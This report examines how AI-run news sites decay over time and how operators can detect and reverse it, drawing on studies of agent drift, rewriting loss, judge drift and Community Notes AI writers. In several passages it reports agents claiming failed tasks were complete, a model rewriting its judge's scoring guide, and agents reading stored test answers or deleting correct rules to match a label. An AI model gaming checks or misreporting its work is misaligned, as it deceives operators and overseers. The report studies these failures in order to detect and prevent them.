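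Narrowing can affect subject matter as well as vocabulary. An agent that has just covered one injustice may search for more about it and find campaigners' pages, so that by evening its history is full of material about the cause. This might explain Claude Haiku 4.5's turn to activism after one story, though that is only a plausible reading. Checking each broadcast for accuracy wouldn't have caught such a change.

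A site with a fixed list of sources is less exposed to this. RuntimeWire's program fetches whatever its sources publish, including stories no agent would have searched for. But once the site has chosen a story, its agents still write their own queries to research it.

Experienced agents may also stop looking things up. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave six models tasks in a calendar, a to-do list and an email program. After an agent completed one task, the researchers quietly changed a detail of the program, such as renaming the field for a meeting's participants from "attendees" to "guests", and set a similar task. The program accepted requests in the old form and returned no error, but it ignored the outdated part, so an agent could create a meeting with nobody invited.

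When only the documentation listed the right fields, agents new to the program always checked it first, but experienced agents did so in at most 6% of runs, whether or not anything had changed. With complete documentation available, new agents succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, while agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26% to 49%. One model considered searching but chose not to because "I already know the format". In 347 of 348 failed runs, the agent reported that the task was done.

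In the experiment, the problem grew with the number of earlier tasks, which is worrying for a publication that runs for months. For example, a court might start numbering months from zero in its database, so that April is 3 instead of 4. An agent used to the old system would read 3 as March and report every hearing a month early, probably without flagging a problem. Telling the agents about an update barely helped.

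A tight budget can also make agents check less. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Nakayashiki in which agents inherited notes containing an outdated restriction. Agents that could use only two of their six actions for verification rarely checked the original record, while those that could use four checked it in 88.7% of cases. An operator who cuts the search budget may therefore make the site rely more on its own old notes without changing any editorial rule.

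Copying can preserve good habits as well. When the researchers wrote the earlier task themselves and included a step in which the agent checked its result, the agents copied the check too, and most of the harm disappeared. An archive of carefully checked work may therefore help keep standards up.

### Goals that reward something other than accuracy

The stations had to make money. The Gemini agent sold a startup a month of on-air advertising for $45, while Grok invented sponsors. Commercial radio is full of sponsor messages, so a model asked to sound like a profitable station may produce them even if it has no sponsors, just as a model writing a news story may invent an expert to quote.

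Strictly speaking, an agent that follows a bad goal hasn't drifted. If the operator asks for profit and the agent neglects accuracy, the goal was flawed from the first day. It is harder to say whether an agent with a good goal will abandon it under pressure.

*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated investment fund. An agent traded shares each quarter under standing instructions to pursue one goal, such as maximising profit. It also received news articles and unhappy stakeholders' emails that favoured a conflicting goal, such as cutting carbon emissions. None of these messages told it to change its goal. A news site's agents could face similar pressure from traffic figures, advertisers' complaints and rivals' successes.

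The main drift score compares the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal with and without pressure:

drift = share without pressure − share under pressure

An agent that put 80% of its money into the right shares when left alone and 60% under pressure would have a drift score of 0.2. All four models drifted. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. With that addition, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal through more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

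That wording would be hard to copy in a newsroom, which has more than one goal. Its stories should be accurate, fair, quick and worth reading, and these aims conflict daily. An operator could rank them, for example by stating that speed never justifies skipping a check, but this experiment didn't test rankings.

Arike and colleagues also told some agents to pursue a different goal temporarily and then return to the main one. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the agents drifted from the main goal afterwards. An operator who tells the agents running a new site to chase traffic for the first three months and raise standards later creates much the same conditions. The researchers link the drift to the agents' growing tendency to continue existing patterns as their histories got longer.

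### A new model reading the old model's work

An automated publication that runs for a year will probably use several models, because suppliers replace them often and newer ones tend to be better or cheaper. A replacement can change the output even if the rulebook stays the same. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) found that agents running continuously without a task settled into patterns that depended on the model. Some kept producing projects, while others studied their own behaviour or built abstract theories. The radio stations, which had very loose instructions, also developed quite different personalities. With looser instructions, a publication's character is likely to depend more on the model's own habits.

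A new model can also inherit drift from the model it replaces. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the investment test with newer models. Under pressure alone, they kept to their goal for all 30 rounds apart from minor fluctuations, a clear improvement on the older generation. The researchers then had GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model, run the fund until the model drifted, and gave its history to the newer models. Several that had resisted the pressure, including Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across the tests.

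In a longer version of the test, most models recognised the right goal but only partly acted on it. They put new money into the right shares but never sold the wrong ones they had inherited. A news site could fail in the same way if a better model wrote new stories to a high standard but kept citing a bad archive. Gemini 3.1 Pro was in a similar position when it took over the Gemini station, which had spent 84 days on one template.

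Changing the written goal may not be enough either. In another experiment, the researchers kept the same model throughout but changed its standing instructions to the opposite goal after 15 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. An operator who tightens a rulebook should therefore check that the stories have changed, because some models are influenced more by months of old output than by a new sentence in their instructions.

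These results depend on the setting. When Menon and colleagues ran similar tests in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to rank patients and the choices were simpler, most models recovered from the bad history. News judgement seems closer to the investment task because both have many possible actions and no obvious right answer, but nobody has run this test on a newsroom. The experiments also used only five or ten runs per condition.

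### Damage from repeated rewriting

The radio stations mostly produced new material, so they offer little evidence about repeated editing. The closest example is Grok's weather report, where the station carried an old fact forward until it was wrong. A news site rewrites far more. One agent may summarise a press release, a second turn the summary into an article, and a third turn the article into a podcast script. A site like World Pulse Now also revises each running story when new reports arrive.

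Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured what such editing does to a document. To detect damage without knowing the right answer to every edit, they used edits that can be undone. For example, a model might split an organisation's accounts into one file per category and then, in a new session, merge the files in date order. The result should match the original. They did this with real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, fiction and computer code. Software compared content rather than wording, so 200 grams of butter could become 0.2 kilograms but not 800 grams.

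After 20 edits, the three best of 19 models had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content, and the average across all the models was 50%. Python code was the only kind of document that most models kept essentially intact. Damage kept building up, though more slowly, when the researchers extended the test to 100 edits, and GPT-5.4 ended with a score of 58.7%.

Individual documents mostly suffered sudden damage, even though these averages decline gradually. A model often made several edits almost perfectly and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single pair of edits. Such failures account for about 80% of the damage. Weaker models tended to delete material, which leaves a visible gap, while the strongest ones more often kept the material but made it wrong. An operator who looks at an average quality score might therefore miss the few ruined stories behind a gradual decline.

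A short trial before launch may not reveal the problem. After two edits, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored nearly the same, at 91.5% and 91.1%. After 20 edits, GPT-5 scored 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 scored 64.1%.

The numbers are probably too pessimistic for news. Splitting and merging whole files is harder than adding a paragraph to a story. A newsroom can also return to its sources, while these models saw only the previous version. Models are also improving fast. GPT-4o scored 14.7% on the same test, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%, so current models would very likely do better.

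In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. They had Gemini 3 Flash pass on the story's important parts to another copy of the model, which did the same, for 100 steps. They repeated the whole chain 100 times. Gemini 3 Flash also ran Backlink Broadcast for most of the radio trial.

Of the 26 facts and other details tracked, an average of 8.8 survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the text settled at about 50 words. The city's name always survived, while vote counts survived 30% of the time. Hedges, such as a councilman's view that the budget was "likely to increase", had a half-life of one step. At that rate, only a quarter of them would remain after one rewrite by a reporter agent and another by a copy desk agent, and any prediction that survived without its hedge would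 read as fact.

Some of this loss follows from the instructions, which told the models to choose the important parts, but the models chose badly by a newsroom's standards. A separate chain began with a balanced text that presented three points of view on data privacy, and on average fewer than one survived. People who read texts from the end of such chains found them more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts. Readers are therefore unlikely to complain about this kind of decay, and an operator who judges quality by audience ratings might see an improvement.

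*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked only at certainty. Five models rewrote single sentences about scientific findings as if for *The New York Times*, and an LLM judge compared how certain each version sounded. The judge agreed with the average human opinion better than a typical individual did. The models changed the level of certainty in 44% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. Journalists' versions of the same findings changed it in 24%, though the journalists worked under different conditions. Across the study's tasks, most models made claims more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them less certain.

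Repeated rewriting made this worse for some texts. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% became more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five. For scientific findings, nearly all the change came with the first rewrite. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many words expressing doubt as the scientific ones, so each rewrite had more of them to remove.

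Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains moved towards a middle level of certainty instead. They started with ten texts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absurdly confident, and after 100 steps all ten had nearly the same moderate tone. In both studies, cautious claims became firmer. This matters for news because early reports of a crime or a disaster are usually cautious for good reason.

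Written instructions slow the drift. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty, the share of distorted news rewrites fell from 64% to 42%. Exaggeration and understatement became about equally common, so the overall bias nearly disappeared, though many individual sentences were still wrong. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) shows the effect of removing such an instruction. An earlier study had found that AI agents pass on rumours quite faithfully, but it had told them to be as accurate as possible. Without that instruction, the messages lost their original meaning significantly faster.

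These are small but direct tests of whether a written norm can hold back decay. In both, the norm helped but did not stop the decay. Technical settings are less dependable. In chains of translations, *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found less distortion when prompts were restrictive and temperature, which sets how random the model's word choices are, was controlled. But when Belem and colleagues removed the randomness, certainty became more distorted. A setting that keeps the facts stable could therefore make the tone less faithful.

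Rewriting damages one story at a time. The damage becomes drift when the site bases new stories on its own archive, because an article that lost its hedges in March can then be the source for one in June.

### Why none of this requires retraining

People often explain this kind of decline as model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. It happens when developers train each new model on text generated by earlier ones. Rare words, facts and styles gradually disappear, so each generation produces a narrower range of text. The damage is in the model's parameters, the numbers set during training.

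In the experiments above, the model's parameters stayed fixed. Only the text it read changed, such as its own history, a rule it had written, another model's decisions or an earlier version of a document. Wang and colleagues draw the same distinction between model collapse and the errors that regenerate through an agent's memory. At Backlink Broadcast, the catchphrase went from its first use to 229 uses a day in eight days, and the model was Gemini 3 Flash throughout.

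A supplier's assurance that it trained its model on clean, human-written text offers little protection against this kind of drift, because the site can start feeding the model its own output on the first day. The drift should be easier to reverse, since clearing the model's history gives it a fresh start, whereas a collapsed model has to be retrained. But clearing the history won't repair damaged stories already in the archive.

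The two problems can also make each other worse. If developers train future models on what automated sites publish, a model could learn to repeat a catchphrase or leave out a hedge, and every publication that used the model would then start with that habit.

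## Detecting decay and restoring quality

Detecting drift requires comparing stories from different months. Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, told the Reuters Institute that newsrooms will increasingly need people who look for patterns across all of the AI's output, as well as people who check individual items.

### Six measurements

An operator could track six figures from month to month. Every one of them can improve while the journalism gets no better.

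| Measure | Decay it can show | How to improve it without better journalism |
|---|---|---|
| Audited error rate | More stories contain false claims | Write vaguer stories, or use a lenient auditor |
| Share of claims with a working source | Stories rest on less evidence | Link to any page that loads |
| Number of distinct sources | Research narrows to a few outlets | Cite several rewrites of one report |
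| Repeated phrasing | The system copies its own past output | Have the model swap in synonyms |
| Share of drafts held back | Drafts get worse, or the gate gets weaker | Retry failed drafts, or change the pass mark |
| Time taken to correct errors | Complaints go unanswered | Delete disputed stories at once, or log only easy complaints |

The easiest standard to check automatically is whether links to sources work. The social network X checks this for AI programs that write Community Notes, the short fact-checks that appear under posts. A new program must first pass a test that requires working links in at least 95% of its last 50 notes (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). Links break over time, so a site should compare stories that were the same age when it tested their links.

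A count of distinct sources can miss a growing reliance on a few of them. Suppose a site cites ten sources ten times each in March. In September it still cites all ten, but one of them supplies 91 of the 100 citations. Kraishan and colleagues therefore also used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every source gets equal use and approaches 1 when a single source dominates. In this example it rises from 0 to 0.81.

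Software can measure repeated phrasing by counting how many stories share a run of, say, four words with earlier stories. This would have exposed the Gemini radio station's catchphrase within days. Some repetition, such as "did not respond to a request for comment", is harmless, so changes in the count over time matter more than the count itself.

The share of drafts held back is the hardest measure to interpret. A fall could mean better drafts or a weaker gate, and retries can hide failures, as they may have done in Corporate Monitor's pass rate. The share also depends on the mix of subjects. In June 2026 X's own note-writing program, the Community Writer, held back 72% of its drafts for posts that several users had asked to have checked, and 88% for posts with the weakest signs of demand. X sets stricter thresholds for posts with weak demand, and fewer of those posts are misleading. A news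 site that added a poor feed might see a similar rise in the share held back. An operator can test the gate directly by adding drafts with known errors to the queue and counting how many it stops.

An outsider can measure errors, links, sources and phrasing from the published pages, but needs to copy the pages on the day they are published in case the operator changes or deletes them. Only the operator can see complaints and drafts that were held back.

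### How many stories an audit needs

An audit estimates the error rate of the whole site from a random sample of stories. Suppose that 2% of stories normally contain an error and the operator wants to know if the share rises to 5%. The required sample is approximately

*n* = [*z*₁√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ is the normal share and *p*₁ is the higher one. If the operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real rise, *z*₁ is 1.645 and *z*₂ is 0.842:

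*n* = [1.645 × 0.140 + 0.842 × 0.218]² / 0.03² ≈ 190

Among 190 stories, the auditor would expect about four flawed ones at the normal rate and nine or ten at the higher rate. The alarm should sound at eight flawed stories. Because flawed stories come in whole numbers, the true chance of catching the rise is closer to 74%, and a sample of 200 raises it to 79%.

An audit of 190 stories takes 95 hours at half an hour per story. A site that publishes 50 stories a day, or about 1,500 a month, can complete the audit every month by checking one story in eight. At that rate, a site that publishes five a day would need ten months. If it checked every story, it would finish in 38 days, but the work would take two and a half hours a day, which is close to hiring a part-time editor.

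Smaller changes take much longer to detect. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% requires about 1,400 stories, which is more than nine months of the small site's output. Both calculations assume that the operator knows the normal rate. If the 2% is only an estimate from an earlier audit, each audit needs about 460 stories to detect even the larger change.

If a monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a site whose quality never changes has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The operator can require stronger evidence, or confirm each alarm with a fresh sample before acting on it. The sample must also include stories the operator has since deleted, because otherwise deleting bad stories would lower the measured error rate.

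### When the judge changes

Many operators will give the audit to an LLM judge to avoid paying for those 95 hours. Suppose the judge catches 80% of flawed stories but also fails 3% of sound ones. A true error rate of 2% is then measured as 4.5%, and a true rate of 5% as 6.9%. The measured rates are closer together than the true ones, so the audit needs about 580 stories instead of 190 to tell them apart. That may be affordable, since software does the reading. But if the judge later starts failing 6% of sound stories, a site with a true error rate of 2% will see its measured rate rise from 4.5% to 7.5%, even though its stories haven't gotten worse.

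A publication's standards can shift when a supplier replaces the model that judges submissions. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. With the newer Mistral, a fixed pass mark would have let through either nearly every proposal or almost none.

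An operator who read the new Mistral's comments would have noticed nothing wrong, because they were still specific to each proposal. The model could also still tell sound proposals from flawed ones when it listed defects instead of giving a score. The newer Qwen and Gemma models were better at telling them apart than their predecessors. So even switching to a better judge can make new monthly figures impossible to compare with earlier ones.

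Even an unchanged judge can come to agree less with human evaluators when the material changes, a problem *PromptOps* (2026) calls judge drift. A judge that works well on product launches may do badly when the site moves into court reporting. Changing the writing model can have a similar effect. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that using a judge's error rates on one model's stories to correct another model's scores can distort the results even when the models differ only moderately, especially in comparisons between the models.

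Changes to the scored system may also exploit weaknesses in the scoring. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a model that rewrote an LLM judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to human ones. In an early prototype, the model replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text with no ratings, and the surrounding software filled in a default of 3 out of 5. That default was closer to the average human rating than the original judge's scores were, so the measured error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder. Treating a missing score as a failure would have prevented this.

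### Testing the judge on old stories

A publication can test its judge by keeping a fixed set of old stories, some with known errors and some that people have checked and found sound, and having the judge score them again at regular intervals. The stories and the human verdicts never change, so if the scores move by more than the usual random variation, the judge must have changed.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested this method on chatbot answers and summaries of online posts. The set contained 200 items with human ratings, and the judge rescored one of them for every five new items. Li then replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gives slightly higher scores. On the chatbot answers, the method detected the switch in all 60 simulated runs, but in only four of 60 when the set had 50 items and the judge rescored them a quarter as often. On the summaries, it detected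 the switch in 50 of 60 runs with the larger set.

Detection took a median of 498 new items on the chatbot answers. That would be about ten days for a site publishing 50 stories a day and 100 days for one publishing five. A small site could rescore the whole set every week instead of waiting for new stories.

Li also made the judge stricter, which sometimes caused the main monitor to report a decline in quality that hadn't happened. The system attributed the alarm to the judge if the fixed set also triggered one within the next 300 items. This was correct in 110 of 120 runs on the chatbot answers and in all 120 on the summaries. A common alternative, which repeats a standard statistical test after every new score, raised false alarms in 75% of the chatbot runs in which nothing had changed.

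The judge's average score can stay the same while its scores for individual stories reverse. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) therefore suggests also comparing how the judge ranks the fixed items over time. The set needs occasional additions, because a new judge may have been trained on the old stories and their published corrections. Neither Li nor Zhang and Yang used news articles, so a newsroom would have to find out for itself how many stories it needs.

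### Repairing the system

Once the operator knows that the stories have changed and the judge hasn't, the simplest remedy is to clear the agents' accumulated history. The experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Menon and colleagues support this. Wahi's later system, PROCTOR, improves the instructions for AI agents that review contracts and other material. It starts its helper agents afresh in each round and keeps whatever has to last in two files that a person can read. Nobody has measured how well clearing the history works at a news site.

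A news site needs a record of what it has reported and corrected. Summarising the record keeps it short, but Ghafouri and Ferrara found that repeated summarising loses hedges and facts. It would be safer to write each new summary from the original sources and to keep corrections in a separate list that no agent can rewrite.

The rulebook also needs protection from the agents. In one of Wahi's cases, agents passed 100% of their tests by reading stored answers, though their true ability was about 68%. In another, a mistaken label led the system to delete correct compliance rules so that its results would match the label. PROCTOR now lets only one component change files, and no language model can override a fixed check that rejects a change. A newsroom could likewise give its writing agents a read-only rulebook and hide the test stories from them. Wahi's account is a field report with no controlled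 comparison, so it shows that agents exploit such access but not how much the protection helps.

Operators can catch some problems before they start by testing a new model on past stories. The evidence for this is best for judges. Zhang and Yang's test takes about 200 scoring calls and identifies which of three problems a new judge has. If its scores have all shifted but the stories rank in the same order, the operator can adjust the scale. If the order has changed, the operator has to rescore the old stories. If it gives most stories the same score, the operator shouldn't use it. Zhang and Yang set the criteria after seeing some of their data, but the criteria gave matching diagnoses on two further pairs of models.

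To test a new writing model, the operator could give it the saved sources for past stories and have people compare its drafts with the published ones. The test should include the site's real history and many rounds of editing, because the first few rounds may not reveal the damage, as Laban and colleagues found. It should also include a few assignments about invented events, which the model ought to refuse. No published trial shows that this design prevents drift at a publication.

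A separate supervising model can review changes to the instructions or look for patterns across many stories. PROCTOR has one, called the Teacher, which checks things that fixed rules can't, such as whether a new instruction is generally useful or only fits one test case. But when the Teacher rejects a change, its objection stays available to the model that proposed it, so the next attempt may satisfy the Teacher without fixing the fault. A supervisor may also miss the same errors as the writing model. There is some evidence that a second model finds errors in individual drafts, but no controlled evidence that one maintains a publication's standards for months.

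X already uses automatic pausing. Most AI writers can earn a higher limit, up to 500 notes a day, if human raters find enough of their notes helpful. If raters have judged three of a writer's last five decided notes unhelpful, its limit drops to five notes a day. If they have judged eight of the last ten unhelpful, the limit drops to two under a rule that Miller and colleagues call a "quality regression killswitch".

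The killswitch is designed for a sudden collapse. If the share of a writer's decided notes that raters find unhelpful tripled from 11% to 33%, any given set of ten verdicts would have only about a 0.3% chance of triggering it. The milder limit is more sensitive, with a 21% chance for each set of five verdicts, up from about 1% before the increase. Miller and colleagues don't report how often either limit has taken effect.

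X's Community Writer also deletes notes that seem likely to fail, often before they get an unhelpful verdict. Deleted notes lower its overall success rate but don't appear among the last five or ten verdicts. A writer could therefore avoid a pause under the published rule by deleting likely failures early.

### Human ratings from outside

On X, human volunteers decide whether a note written by software appears under a post. They rate each proposed note, and it appears only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. The algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, so a large group with similar opinions can't approve a note alone. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to appear.

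X opened the program to AI writers in September 2025. Early on, eight of them wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes, Indicator found. By September 2026, six accounts that X operates wrote 55% of all notes rated helpful, according to DiResta (2026) in *Briefing*. Miller and colleagues, who work on the program, report that the number of helpful notes per day grew by 86% in the year after AI writers joined.

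Raters have mostly liked the AI notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that raters found 18.0% of AI notes helpful in the first seven months, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Most of the rest never received enough ratings for a verdict. Among notes that received a verdict, raters found 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes helpful. However, the AI writers may have had easier posts, since X gives them posts that users have already flagged.

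Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared 1,614 notes their program wrote between November 2025 and January 2026 with human notes on the same posts. Raters found 13.1% of the AI notes helpful, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. But where a post had both kinds, the human note usually came first, and later notes get fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores than the human notes. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all gave AI notes better ratings on average, although the difference was smallest on the right.

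Only about 9% of the notes from X's own accounts are now rated helpful, half the rate that the R Street Institute found for AI notes in general. The rate could have fallen because X expanded the program, even if the quality of the notes has not decayed. AI writers submitted about 31,000 notes in the seven months that R Street studied, whereas the Community Writer alone submitted notes on roughly 40,000 posts in June 2026, including many posts that few people had asked about. The newer figure also includes deleted notes, which the older one may not.

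The shortage of raters limits the whole system. About 88% of all notes are waiting for more ratings, and DiResta writes that the share has been fairly stable for three years. X has also tried notes that an AI drafts and then revises in response to raters' suggestions. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes. The suggestions made the notes more helpful, especially when they challenged a draft's main claim. Yet these notes reached the public less often than notes written by people or AI alone, partly because too few people took part.

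Raters may also fail to agree on a true statement. DiResta's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) describes false claims that officials had rigged the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. Fact-checkers, the Associated Press and the state's governor disputed the claims, and both people and AI programs proposed notes, but none was approved. A news site with the same rule might publish little about disputed elections, however accurate its reporting. The rule can also reward pleasing the raters. X trains its writer on past ratings, so the writer learns what people find helpful, which is not always what is true.

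Using human ratings to decide what to publish would be demanding for a news site. At ten ratings per story, a site publishing 50 stories a day would need 500 ratings daily from people with a range of views, and checking an article with 30 claims takes much longer than checking a short note. A monthly audit by outside raters would be more realistic, since ten ratings for each of 190 stories comes to 1,900. This is only a design, and the raters would still need the sources to judge whether a convincing story was true.

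## Money, platforms and law

Checking every claim costs a site that publishes 50 stories a day at least $315 daily, and an audit of 190 stories adds 95 hours of work. Neither raises advertising income, because advertisers pay for views whether or not a story is true. An operator therefore needs another reason to pay for standards, such as the risk that readers might leave or that a search engine or court might penalize mistakes.

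### What an article earns and what a check adds

A basic automated site costs very little to set up. 404 Media paid a freelancer $365.63 for Prototype.Press, a plagiarising site powered by ChatGPT, which published dozens of articles in about a week. TopTut's *The True Cost of WordPress Autoblogging in 2026* estimates that generating a post costs 2 cents, and fact-checking and enriching it costs $5. These are only a blog's estimates, but the $5 is close to the $6.30 that DeepFact-Eval's cheaper check would cost for an article with 30 claims. Checking the claims one at a time would cost $34.80.

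The advertising network Adsterra has published figures from a site that gets about 95% of its traffic from Google Discover, the feed of recommended articles on Android phones and in Google's apps. MarTech Series reports that the site earned $6,976 from 8.45 million ad impressions (single displays of an advert), or about 83 cents per thousand. The rate depends heavily on where readers live. The *Adsterra Monetization Case Study* gives 34 cents per thousand in India and $23.30 in the United States. Adsterra was advertising its own service, so it probably didn't choose a site with poor results.

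From these figures, an article needs roughly this many ad impressions to cover its cost:

| Production | Cost per article | Indian rate | Site's average rate | US rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text, no check | $0.02 | 59 | 24 | 1 |
| Claims checked ten at a time | $6.32 | 18,600 | 7,700 | 270 |
| Claims checked one at a time | $34.82 | 102,700 | 42,200 | 1,500 |

One visit can produce many ad impressions. BestMediaInfo describes AI-generated slideshows that cost less than $2.25 each and run to as many as 56 slides, with up to eight adverts per slide, or 448 adverts in total before any refresh. At 83 cents per thousand impressions, seven readers who clicked through to the end of such a slideshow would cover the cost of making it.

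A site with mostly American readers could easily afford the cheaper check. But the check doesn't bring in more readers, so it pays for itself only by preventing a loss. At $315 a day, it costs about $115,000 a year. If losing its search traffic would cost the site $500,000, the check is worth buying only if it lowers the yearly risk of that loss by at least 23 percentage points.

Some income doesn't depend on readers. News Media Coalition's *Over 4,000 Fake AI News Sites Gaming Google Discover* explains that many of the French sites on Manach's list sell links to other websites, which use them to rank higher in search results. The buyer of a link has no reason to care whether the article around it is accurate.

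Similar businesses can have very large margins. Fortune (2025) profiled a man named Davis who runs a network of AI-generated YouTube videos, some of which are six hours long and cost as little as $60 to make. He reported monthly revenue of $40,000 to $60,000 and costs of about $6,500, and Fortune saw payout records for individual channels. He could triple his spending and still keep more than half the revenue, but it isn't clear what he would gain.

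### Brown Brothers Media

Brown Brothers Media made money from reputations that other people had built. Three Australian brothers, Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, founded the company in Singapore in 2020. According to The A.V. Club's *Read This*, they set up in Vietnam, where living and labour were cheap, and hired gig workers there and elsewhere in Southeast Asia to produce content. Several of the early sites were the brothers' own, including Ideapod and Hack Spirit. *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) found that the company bought more sites from other people as it automated more of its writing.

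In September 2024, Justin Brown posted a video arguing that writers should be "scared right now" about AI. Former insiders told Harrison Dupré and Christian that a few months earlier the company had fired a large share of its writers, which the video didn't mention.

The company then bought established publications. It paid a six-figure sum for Silicon Canals, a Dutch site founded in 2014 that covers European startups. According to the Silicon Canals announcement, the site's editorial focus was expected to "continue uninterrupted" under its existing editor-in-chief. The company also bought VegOut, a plant-based food magazine, and Space Daily, which had covered spaceflight for more than three decades. "We do not buy sites to strip them for parts," Justin Brown wrote in *Expanding Our Network*. But VegOut's founder, Maggie Ortlieb, complained that the buyers had turned it into "just another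 AI-written content website".

Harrison Dupré and Christian counted many thousands of articles a month across the network. The company said its whole team was 25 people for 12 publications, a figure that appears to include designers and developers. If the network published 5,000 articles a month, each of the 25 would have had to review nine or ten every working day.

In a May 2025 press release, Brown Brothers Media claimed more than 50 million page views a month and credited Google Discover and search. Outsiders can't easily verify that number, but if it is right, the network had more page views than NPR. Its articles often filled the top of Google News' "For You" tab, sometimes with several slight variations on one story.

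The company says its income comes mainly from display advertising but doesn't publish the amount. With one advert per page view, 50 million monthly views would earn about $41,000 at the Adsterra site's average rate and nearly $1.2 million at the American rate. Running the cheaper check on 5,000 articles would cost $31,500, about three quarters of the lower estimate and less than 3% of the higher one. If many of its readers were American, the company could have afforded to check every article.

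Space Daily put some effort into looking reliable. *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* (Tangermann, 2026) examines two of the site's authors. "Dr. Katherine Chen" had supposedly spent fifteen years designing autonomous systems for deep-space missions at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and "Dr. James Whitfield" was supposedly an aerospace medicine researcher at the European Space Agency. The agency said it had no record of him, NASA declined to comment, and Futurism concluded that neither person exists. By its estimate, Space Daily was getting ten million page views a month.

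The company admitted to Futurism that before May 2026 its sites had used bylines that didn't belong to real people, and that some of the biographies listed false credentials. "That was wrong," it said, adding that in May it had stopped using those bylines, started to remove or correct the older articles, and published editorial standards.

Its own website makes this harder to accept. In *Investing in Editorial Quality Across Our Network*, which was online by early May, Justin Brown described the past year's work on standards and stated that "our writers are real people with real expertise". The company now says it stopped inventing authors at about that time. In its *Editorial Guidelines* (2026), dated May, Brown Brothers Media promises that human editors fact-check and approve everything, and that each pen name belongs to a real team member or freelancer. But a separate page on its editorial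 framework allows a pen name to be an "editorial device" for personal essays if the byline page says so, which means a personal essay need not come from a real person.

Futurism published its main investigation on September 17, 2026, and by September 30 the network had stopped publishing. The company's plans continued, and on October 19 Silicon Canals (2026) posted a new policy under which AI "may produce much of an initial draft" and a team member reviews and approves every article. A named byline now identifies the person who approved the article, who may not have written it.

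### Why Quartz spends money on newsletters

Quartz also fills its website cheaply, but it has more to lose. Its 52 articles on October 8 averaged about 385 words, and Waugh found that most of the site's output is rewrites. If the reporter costs $200 a day, each article costs less than $4, which is below TopTut's price for a fact-check alone. The reporter's page has no photograph, biography or email address, so a reader who spots a mistake can't easily write to the person responsible.

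The newsletters are different because Quartz knows who receives them. It claimed more than a million subscribers when Redbrick bought it and planned to connect the brand to Paved, a platform for making money from newsletters. Subscribers can cancel after a bad newsletter, whereas visitors from search may never have planned to return. Waugh also notes that falling traffic from Google and social media has made journalism on the open web harder to fund. It therefore makes commercial sense for Quartz to put original reporting in the newsletters, where it has valuable readers to lose.

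The standards of Quartz's website may already have been low before it declined. Its former owner, G/O Media, tried AI-generated articles at nearly every site it later sold, according to Futurism's *The Spanfeller Touch*.

### Search and news rankings

Google can do more damage to most automated sites than any regulator, because it supplies their readers. Since March 2024 its spam policy has covered "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings. The policy applies whether people or software wrote the pages, and Google can rank them lower or remove them from its results.

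Another rule covers buying an abandoned web address to exploit its reputation. Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck* describes a Serbian entrepreneur who ran more than 2,000 such sites, including the former blog The Hairpin and a former official Vatican website. Brown Brothers Media bought publications that were still running, so it is less clear that this rule would have applied.

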